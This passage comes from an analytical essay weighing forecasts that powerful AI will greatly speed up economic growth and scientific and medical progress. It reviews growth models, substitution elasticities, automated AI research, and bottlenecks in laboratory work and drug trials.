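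The January draft covers only the first case and uses an elasticity of 0.5. Output per person is 4% above its old trend in 2040, after about 20 years, and 19% above after about 40. People usually quote these figures, and Coey used the 4% to illustrate how far apart economists and AI researchers are. The March version replaced them with results for an elasticity of 0.3, in which output is 13% above trend in 2060 and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones showed slightly higher numbers in a talk in May, including a 15% gain, apparently also for 2060.

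In the second case, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 in the March version and 13% in the May slides. It then keeps rising without limit unless some essential tasks always need people.

Both cases have the same elasticity, so the gap between 2% growth and 10% comes entirely from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. In the first case, machines start by taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, they would take over half of them in about 40 years. In the second, the starting rate is about 4%, and the same change would take about 17 years. Amodei expects AI to outperform the best people in most fields of cognitive work well before that. The 4% projection therefore describes a world in which AI simply continues past automation, so it can't be evidence that powerful AI will have small effects.

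### The evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between the tasks AI can do and the tasks it can't. Jones and Tonetti infer an upper limit from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that machines already do and also give them new tasks. The elasticity in those studies includes both responses, so it should be higher than the elasticity between tasks.

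They cite recent studies that put the general elasticity at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They also cite a literature survey by Gechert and colleagues. In January they describe it as typical of surveys that find a median of about 0.5, and in March as arguing for a mean of 0.3. Their own assumption changed from 0.5 to 0.3 partly because they read the same survey differently.

Korinek and colleagues base their assumed value of 0.5 on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. Even Jones, who co-wrote both papers, does not always use the same number.

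Spending on computers provides more direct evidence. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply as its price collapsed. Instead, computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. This fits an elasticity below 1. During that rise, firms were finding new uses for computers faster than the price was falling. AI's share of income could similarly grow for years before any decline, so a rising share would not by itself refute the weak-link view.

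The evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between tasks has been below 1 in the economy so far, probably between 0.2 and 0.7. With values in that range, output in the worked example with half the tasks free rises to between 2.4 and 10 times its old level.

### The fast side's replies

The most direct reply is that AI will learn the remaining tasks too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general work around the end of this decade, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Output would still have a limit, but it would be something like energy rather than a shortage of electricians.

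The author accepts Jones and Tonetti's logic but disputes their dates. Comparing their two cases supports the author's emphasis on the speed of automation. The evidence for the author's own dates is weaker, consisting largely of the rising length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests and similar progress on other cognitive benchmarks. The author assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern, but a program's ability to work on software for a day does not show that a machine can rewire an old house.

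Another reply is that firms can redesign a process so that it no longer needs the weak link. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that AI has changed less than people expected mainly because most organisations use it to speed up workflows designed for a world without AI. Digital cameras, for example, removed the need to develop film, which has the same effect on output as making that step take no time or resources.

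Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, but they assume that every task on their list stays necessary forever. That probably makes their projections too low over several decades. But redesigning work can also add tasks. A firm that has AI draft its contracts needs somebody to check them, and if tasks are complements, the checking becomes a new weak link.

The last reply is that past elasticities may not apply to AI. They describe how firms and households responded to machines that each did only a few things, and people may find more substitutes when one technology can do almost any office task. For instance, a patient might accept a video consultation with an AI instead of visiting a clinic. This is possible, but substitution does not always get easier with time. Food has become cheaper over two centuries, yet people have not replaced housing or medical care with it. Anyone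 who relies on an elasticity near or above 1 should name the scarce things that AI's output would replace.

### Two common errors

The share of tasks AI can do can differ from the share of jobs it eliminates, though many forecasts treat the two as the same. If AI can do 30% of all tasks, it might do 30% of every job and eliminate none, or it might do every task in 30% of jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

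Suppose AI does the tasks that now fill three quarters of a radiologist's time. Each radiologist can then see four times as many patients, and the work that remains becomes more valuable. Employment falls only if the number of patients grows less than fourfold. A taxi driver is in a worse position, because a self-driving car does nearly the whole job and leaves little for the driver to specialise in.

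The other error is to assume, without giving a reason, that people will keep doing certain tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest several that seem likely to stay human for at least several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to overtake people by about 2030 at whichever of these the economy needs to grow. These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons. Rewiring is hard because robots lack dexterity, which engineers may fix. Negotiation may depend on who has the authority to sign, which lawmakers can change. Sport depends on what spectators want to watch, which better machines may never change.

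The share of tasks that people keep matters as much as whether they keep any. If people keep 5% of tasks forever and AI makes the rest free, then with an elasticity of 0.3 the worked formula still gives 72 times today's output. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year, but by then the economy would be far richer than a century of ordinary growth would make it.

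## Test the case for explosive growth

Human labour limits output as long as people have to do some essential part of the work. The case for explosive growth (30% a year or more) starts from AI that can do all or nearly all of the work, so that an economy can manufacture more labour. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two feedback loops that could follow. In the first, machines produce more machines, and in the second, they improve themselves by doing research. They find that the first loop would raise growth dramatically on its own, whereas automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. People often conflate the two loops when they argue about explosive growth, although the loops depend on different numbers.

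### Machines that build more machines

Today an economy can't grow for long just by adding equipment. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more laptops around the world. At first people get more done, but eventually nobody is left to use another one. If machines can also do the users' jobs, this limit disappears, and a second factory full of machines produces as much as the first. Output then rises in proportion to capital, and

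growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

where depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose the economy saves 25% of its output, each dollar of capital yields a third of a dollar of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out. Growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. So an economy in which machines do everything could grow no faster than the world economy does now.

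For the economy to grow by 15% a year, the saving rate times output per unit of capital would have to be 0.20 instead of 0.083. Saving might rise, because income would shift to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of it. But even a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian economies have reached, would by itself raise growth to only 8%. With saving at 25%, each dollar of capital would have to produce 80 cents of output a year. Most of the increase therefore has to come from cheaper or more productive machines.

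Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate growth from the price of a digital worker. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and calculate that a machine with that much computing power cost roughly $15,000 at the time. At that price, growth passes 30% if the economy saves a fifth of its output and depreciation is negligible. In their model, making the worker ten times cheaper raises growth before depreciation about fivefold. This gives the following results for a saving rate of 25%.

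| Cost of one digital worker | Saving rate × output per unit of capital | Growth if 5% of capital wears out each year | Growth if 30% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | 0.083 | 3% | none |
| $37,000 | 0.20 | 15% | none |
| $15,000 | 0.38 | 33% | 8% |
| $5,000 | 0.81 | 76% | 51% |

The last column matters because AI chips last only a few years. The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, a digital worker costs $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost down to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

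Physical work is the larger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. If every digital worker needed one, the cost per worker would be $115,000 and growth would fall to about 4%. If each robot worked three shifts a day, the cost per job would fall to $38,000 and growth would go back up to about 14%. The first loop therefore depends heavily on cheap robots, because without them people would still do the physical tasks, even if digital workers were cheap.

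If technology also improves, growth keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues show that the rate of improvement adds directly to growth, and that improvement also raises output per unit of capital every year. How long growth takes to reach 30% depends mostly on how fast research advances. With improvement of 2% a year, the economy in the first example starts at about 5% growth and takes 70 years to reach 30%. With improvement of 10% a year, it starts at 13% and takes less than 12 years.

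### Machines that do research

Economists describe research with an idea production function. A common version is

growth of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because two teams may make the same discovery. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found in 2020 that ideas do get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One reason is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Another is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Aghion and colleagues think AI might escape the second problem, since it can absorb far more knowledge than a person.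 It would still face the first, because being better at research does not increase the number of discoveries left to make.

Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom's estimates, which imply that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy. So doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only about a quarter. If no research is duplicated, each doubling of technology takes roughly nine times as much research as the one before.

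Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each new one needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only four years in total, so in the model software becomes infinitely efficient by then. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. Progress stays at a constant pace if each doubling needs exactly twice as much research, which corresponds to λ/φ = 1.

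Technology in general is far below that line, at 0.32, so automating research alone would not make it accelerate without limit. AI software may offer better returns than the rest of the economy, as the argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

The result changes when the economy also reinvests its output in machines. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then accelerates without limit if

λ/φ + β > 1

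where β measures how output responds to more machines. If doubling every machine doubles output, β is 1, and the sum is 1.32. The condition fails only if β is below 0.68, for example because land or energy runs short. This is why so many growth models predict an explosion once machines can do everything. The prediction doesn't require ideas to become easy to find, but it does require machines to replace labour throughout the economy.

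The same function gives a rough test of whether a century of progress could happen in a decade. For income to multiply by 7.2, with capital keeping pace, technology has to rise about 3.7-fold. At Bloom's rate, that would take about 1,400 years of research at today's level of effort. (It normally takes only a century because research effort keeps growing.) Doing it in ten years would take about 140 times today's effort. Three million copies of a powerful AI, each working 50 times as fast as a person, would do the work of 150 million researchers. If the world has about ten million researchers now, that is 15 times today's effort, before allowing for experiments. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would therefore have to grow about tenfold early in the decade, or choose much better research projects than people do.

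### What the main models find

Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts by noting that world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. In his account, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended in about 1880, when richer families in the leading economies began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI workers.

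A simple curve fitted to 12,000 years of data implies infinite output by 2047. Davidson doesn't take this literally, and notes that such curves also imply growth of about 7% today, roughly twice the real figure. The early data are also poor, and may show a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than steady acceleration. He estimates a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century, and a more than one in three chance that it then does. Together these imply a probability of more than 10%, though in an appendix he puts it at about 30%. His evidence gives better reason not to rule out explosive growth than to expect it at any particular time.

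Aghion and colleagues ask how much automation explosive growth requires. If AI does all research tasks and ideas do not get harder to find too quickly, income becomes infinite by a definite date. They also show that growth can explode when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research. Philip Trammell later found an error in the published proof and supplied a correct one. But this case sets the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find at 0.5, while Bloom's estimates imply about 3.1. At 3.1, machines would have to do about three quarters of the tasks in both production and research. The case also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. Most of the evidence puts it below 1, and then machines would have to do every task for growth to explode.

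The research group Epoch AI built a more detailed model, *GATE* (2025). In it, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner sets the level of investment to maximise the value of future consumption. The model leaves out data shortages and all technological progress unrelated to AI.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it has automated 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which investors are uncertain, AI companies capture only part of the value they create, and displaced workers never find other work. In that version, growth was 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive only around full automation.

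The model's standard version predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. But investors may well know about obstacles that the model leaves out, such as the slow spread of new technology through firms and the difficulty of building robots. The model is useful for comparing assumptions, but its dates deserve little weight.

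In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examine how research in one sector can speed up research in others. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads, through better AI researchers, to a further 6%. On its own, that loop fades after a total improvement of about 25%. If better chips and larger budgets contribute another 5%, each 10% improvement leads to a further 11%, and progress accelerates.

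In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and full automation of software research is a strong assumption. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. One of them, Anton Korinek, also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's model, in which AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Both papers date from 2026, so the gap comes from how strongly AI feeds back into research in each model.

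### The objections and the replies

Erdil and Besiroglu collected nine objections and answered each.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Regulation will hold AI back | The economic and military rewards make lasting worldwide restraint unlikely |
| Land, energy and similar inputs can't grow with investment | They will limit output eventually, but probably not before growth has sped up |
| AI will take over tasks slowly | Even a slow transition would probably take 30–40 years, and the last tasks add the most output |
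| People won't be able to make AI do what they want | This blocks explosive growth only if it leaves people with a large share of tasks, such as a quarter |
| Research may be harder than expected | More digital workers raise output even without new ideas |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors, such as leaving out free online services, have been small |
| People will prefer things made by people | AI that can flexibly replace labour could still supply most of what they want |
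| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace human labour in general |
| Physical laws limit growth | Nobody has shown that the limits apply soon enough |

Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that research getting harder would block explosive growth, and unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, uncontrollable AI or poor statistics would. Yet they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. Even if each objection is unlikely to block explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can be high. If each of the nine had an independent 10% chance, the combined chance would be 61%. They point out that the objections are not independent, since several depend on how easily AI's output replaces other things, so the true figure would be lower.

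Matt Clancy bases his case for slower growth on this accumulation. *The Great Inflection?* records a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu on whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would bring growth of ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, which is almost exactly a century of progress in a decade. Assuming such AI is developed, Besiroglu gave this growth a 65% chance and Clancy 10–20%. Besiroglu also thought there was about an 80% chance of such AI arriving this century, so his overall probability is about 52%.

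Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including experiments that take time. For example, rocket designers have to wait for a rocket to fly or blow up before they learn anything. Besiroglu replied that a richer world could launch a hundred different designs at once, plan each test better and replace some tests with simulations. This reply is weaker for experiments that have to run in sequence, a limit Amodei also accepts, and weaker still for drug trials.

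AI research has a version of this problem, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the stock of chips is fixed, adding more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Better software partly makes up for this by reducing the computation each experiment needs, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so some tests will still need a lot of computation. Nobody can tell from the growth equations alone how much this slows the loop.

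On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's failed attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Besiroglu added that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, so governments would struggle to stop people from building one.

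This is a good answer to rules about developing AI but a poor one to rules about who may do a task, because a government can enforce the latter without worldwide surveillance. Davidson replies that one country without such rules would be enough for explosive growth, because others would copy it or fall behind. But a country with 1% of world output, growing by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%, would need about 20 years to match the rest of the world combined. Regulation in the largest economies could therefore delay explosive world growth by decades without preventing it.

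The lack of precedent is harder to weigh. No large economy has sustained growth much above the 10% a year of East Asia's catch-up. Davidson answers that 3% growth was once unprecedented too, and that anyone who ruled out unprecedented rates in the past would have been wrong repeatedly. Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, reviewed Davidson's report and objected to reasoning from ratios of growth rates. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if early growth was really 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is undefined. History reliably shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points, but a rise from 3% to 30% would be nine times as large.

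Jones also pointed out that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people several hundred times richer, and that the owners of old equipment and workers with old skills would fight to stop it. He found a limited period of such growth, perhaps a decade, more plausible. His objection therefore counts less against a century of progress in a decade, which takes 22% annual growth for only ten years, than against growth that never slows down.

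Clancy worries that simplifications in economists' models that do no harm at 2% growth may be badly wrong at 20%. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly considers the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Besiroglu's best response is that the same uncertainty rules out confidence in slow growth. His argument supports taking explosive growth seriously, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 65%, because the models he relies on have never been tested in the conditions they describe.

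### How far AI already speeds up AI research

By 2026 there was some direct evidence on the research loop. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expects it to automate most, and possibly all, of AI research and development within a few years. According to the paper, the evidence that this could compress years of progress into months is preliminary.

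The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If programming were the whole job and AI did 90% of it instantly, research would go ten times as fast. The best available estimate, which Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's judgement of Anthropic, is 1.7 times, with wide uncertainty. AI would produce that speed-up by removing about 41% of the time that research takes. Narayanan's view that coding was a third of a software engineer's work gives a similar figure of 1.5 times, if AI does all the coding instantly. Most of the remaining time presumably goes on choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

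At 1.7 times the old speed, ten years of AI progress would take a little under six. That is a large effect, and it arrived quickly, but it does not show that an explosion has begun, because an explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing. A constant speed-up makes progress faster without making it accelerate, and if ideas keep getting harder to find, even the faster pace will slow. Estimates of 3 times in late 2027 and 6 times a year later would be strong evidence for the loop, especially if the company had not bought many more chips in the meantime. An estimate still near 2 after AI had taken over almost all the programming would suggest that experiments or research judgement had become the limit.

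The evidence also comes from the industry where the loop should be strongest. AI companies do most of their work on computers, know the technology better than anyone and can test a new program within hours. A company that designs batteries or aircraft has to build things before it can learn from them, so 1.7 is probably too high for research in general.

### Why faster software does not mean equally fast growth

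Faster AI research produces better AI models, and economic output rises only when the models can do more kinds of work, firms give them that work and the rest of production keeps up. AI research may soon go ten times as fast, but it is a common mistake to conclude from this that the economy will fit ten years of growth into one.

Faster productivity growth in software would directly add little to GDP growth, because software makes up only about 2% of American GDP. If software productivity grew by 50% a year instead of 10%, GDP growth would rise by about 0.8 percentage points (0.02 × 40), and the gain would shrink as software's share of spending fell. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Besiroglu noted in 2023 that the computing power used to train AI had doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly million-fold increase, and Clancy replied that economic growth had not accelerated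 at all.

Aghion and colleagues consider the extreme case in which AI improves itself until its intelligence is unlimited. If production still needs physical tasks, and AI cannot make those more productive, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the superintelligent AI also discovers how to do physical work far better. They suggest that natural laws may limit such improvements. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get.

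Faster software progress might still lead quickly to economic growth. AI researchers could invent much better robots, and the robots could build more robots, which would start the first loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive their singularity from links like these between sectors. Anyone who predicts explosive growth from faster AI research therefore has to say how fast each link works. If AI companies made ten years of progress in 2027, a hospital could buy the AI of 2037 at the end of that year, but it would still have the same operating theatres, nurses and rules about who may prescribe a drug.

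## Test the claim in science and medicine

Mathematics shows what AI can do when thinking is almost the only scarce input, because it needs no patients or laboratories. Amodei's claim of a century of progress in a decade is primarily about medicine, which needs both. How much of AI's speed in mathematics carries over to medicine depends largely on how long it takes to find out whether an idea is right.

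### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

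If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours, or about 100 years around the clock, in less than four days. OpenAI's researchers helped by choosing the problem, moving agents to it after a smaller group had solved a related one, and having another AI tool pass useful ideas between groups.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was far too long to check by hand. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day.

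A mathematical problem comes with a complete statement, and an agent that tries a bad idea loses a few minutes. Biologists lack both advantages. A biologist who wants to know whether a gene from one plant will work in a bacterium usually has to insert it and see. If the Navier–Stokes proof had needed 100 week-long laboratory tests in a row, the same agents would have taken almost two years.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the closest thing in biology to these proofs. Amodei cites it as a proof of principle. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century, and researchers could clearly test its predictions against new structures. Nobody has a comparable dataset showing which drugs work in people and why.

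### Amodei's argument for biology

Amodei, who used to work as a biologist, gives an argument with five steps.

1. A few discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or changing living things, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists make about one a year.
2. They could have made many of these discoveries years earlier.
3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can work on many at once.
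4. Powerful AI could therefore raise the rate at least tenfold, which gives 50 to 100 major discoveries in 5 to 10 years.
5. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.

He means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods, rather than AI that only analyses data.

The numbers in the first step are his own estimates. He supports them by noting that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. That is fair evidence, but successful researchers also attract the best students and the most money. He adds that many breakthroughs came from small projects that nobody expected much from. But people forget the small projects that failed, so looking only at the successes makes ingenuity seem more reliable than it is.

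CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, is his main example of a discovery that came late. He puts the delay at 25 years, but five to ten is a better estimate of the time that smarter scientists could have saved. When Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA in 1987, nobody knew what it was for. In 2005, three groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could find only with a library of viral DNA that hardly existed in the 1980s. Experiments on yoghurt bacteria showed in 2007 that CRISPR protects against viruses, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues made it cut DNA at places they chose. Some of the delay was avoidable. Francisco Mojica saw the match with viruses in 2003 and spent about two years trying to get a journal to publish it.

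The history of mRNA vaccines is similar. In 1990, researchers showed that mice injected with mRNA make the protein it encodes. The body tends to attack injected mRNA as if it were an infection, and Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way around this in 2005, after funders had turned Karikó down for years. A vaccine also needed tiny fat particles to carry the mRNA into cells, and the United States did not approve a drug using such particles until 2018. Better judgement by funders would have helped a great deal, but several advances still had to come before the vaccines.

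These two cases suggest that better thinking could have removed perhaps a third to a half of the delay. That would make each discovery up to twice as fast, so most of a tenfold increase has to come from working on many discoveries at once.

### Running many experiments at once

Doing research in parallel requires laboratories. McCarty argues in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, that slow and expensive experiments are probably the greatest limit on progress in biology. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Made-to-order DNA costs about $0.10 per letter, 1/200 of its price in 2000, but the price has not fallen since 2020.

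A large protein of 1,000 building blocks needs a gene of 3,000 letters, which costs about $300. An AI could design a million such proteins in an afternoon, but the DNA to test them would cost $300 million. If the price of DNA fell by another factor of 100, the same DNA would cost $3 million. Cheaper materials could therefore speed up biology more than a smarter AI would. McCarty leaves out clinical trials, so this objection concerns the part of biology that Amodei expects to speed up most easily.

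Automated laboratories partly address this problem. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost by 40%. This is close to what Amodei has in mind, but the task suited robots unusually well, because they only had to mix liquids and could measure the result within hours.

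Other work is less predictable. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why one project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. AI agents with good cameras may learn to do this, but until they do, people will have to stay closely involved in the experiments.

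### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that they want the drug to act on. They then look for a substance that affects the target and test it in cells and animals. These steps together often take three to six years, and trials in people follow. The table combines typical trial sizes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), durations and success rates for 2011–2020 from the industry group Biotechnology Innovation Organization, and costs from a 2016 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and two colleagues.

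| Stage | People | Main question | Average time | Share that moves on | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| FDA review | – | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% | – |

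The four stages take 10.5 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. The failure rate is highest in phase 2, when researchers often learn that a drug which worked in animals does not help people.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists the FDA's own durations, which are much shorter: several months for phase 1, up to two years for phase 2 and one to four years for phase 3. The industry figures run from the start of one phase to the start of the next, so they presumably include planning, fundraising and waiting for decisions. A good part of the 10.5 years is therefore time in which nobody is testing anything. (The FDA also gives a lower pass rate for phase 3, 25–30%, so success rates depend on who counts and how.)

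*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives the usual totals of up to 15 years and $2.6 billion per drug. The $2.6 billion matches DiMasi's estimate, which includes the cost of failed drugs. About $1.4 billion of it is money spent. The rest is the return that investors give up while they wait, so faster trials would make drugs cheaper to develop even if every test cost the same.

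### Eroom's law

In 2012, the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues showed that new drugs had become harder to find since 1950, even though research tools had improved. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years and fallen roughly 80-fold in total. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) with "Moore" spelled backwards. The trend is evidence against Amodei's fifth step, which says that medicine simply follows from better tools.

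The tools had improved enormously in the meantime. Chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and machines read DNA more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Scannell and his colleagues suggested four reasons why this had not helped more:

- A new drug has to beat all the old ones, which are now cheap. They compared this with a music industry in which every new song must be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records are free.
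- Regulators ask for more evidence after each scandal and seldom ask for less later.
- Companies added staff and projects without much regard for the return.
- Companies came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target, and this predicts poorly what will happen in a patient.

The last reason matters most for AI. In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that slightly improving how well a laboratory test predicts a drug's effect on people can help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. AI would therefore help more by working out why a disease develops and building a better test of treatments for it than by only designing more molecules, as companies have done since the 1980s. Amodei hopes AI will do this kind of research, but most AI drug companies began by designing molecules.

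For 60 years, better tools did not by themselves produce more drugs per dollar, so the fifth step is the weakest in the argument. But Eroom's law does not prove that science has stopped producing benefits. It counts a drug that cures hepatitis C the same as one that adds a few weeks of life, and the decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010, partly because companies had better genetic evidence for their targets.

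### How many rounds fit into ten years

Researchers use the results of each trial to design the next drug, so the number of trials that can run in sequence matters as much as the number that can run at once.

| What counts as one round | Length | Rounds finished in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to approval at today's speed | 10.5 years | 0 |
| Phases 1 and 2 at today's speed | 5.9 years | 1 |
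| A one-year trial, then six months to design the next drug | 1.5 years | 7 |
| A one-year trial, with the next drug ready at once | 1 year | 10 |

At today's speed, researchers would find out only once in a decade whether their idea works in people. Amodei thinks that a year from start to finish is realistic for a very effective drug and that most treatments need only "a few tries". If he is right about both, a decade is more than enough time for those tries.

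The same delay limits how many discoveries help patients within the decade. Suppose AI makes ten major discoveries a year. If each takes 10.5 years to become a treatment, none of the decade's 100 discoveries reaches patients before it ends. With a five-year delay, 50 do, and with a two-year delay, 80 do. The first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, won approval in late 2023, 11 years after the tool appeared. Laboratories could therefore make "a century of progress in biology" several years before patients notice much.

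Companies can make up for slow rounds by testing many drugs at once. If each has an 8% chance and the drugs fail for unrelated reasons, 30 drugs for the same disease give a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. If they are all based on the same mistaken idea, testing 30 is not much better than testing one. For about two decades, companies tested one drug after another against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Most failed, and the few that regulators have approved slow the disease only modestly.

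### Do very effective drugs pass quickly?

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to tell the benefit from chance. The statistics support him. A trial that compares two groups needs roughly

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 people per group, and a powerful one with d = 1 needs only 16. The leukaemia drug imatinib shows the difference in practice. In an early trial, nearly every patient on an adequate dose had normal blood counts again, and the FDA approved it in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it.

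His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and should have taken about two. Nine months is the time from the first trial injection to emergency authorisation, and full approval came in August 2021. The vaccines worked extremely well. In the trial of the Pfizer vaccine, 162 people fell ill after a placebo and 8 after the vaccine. But the trial also went quickly because it had about 43,000 volunteers in the middle of a pandemic. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have taken about ten times as long to reach 170 cases. Governments had also paid for factories in advance, and companies overlapped phases that they normally run in sequence.

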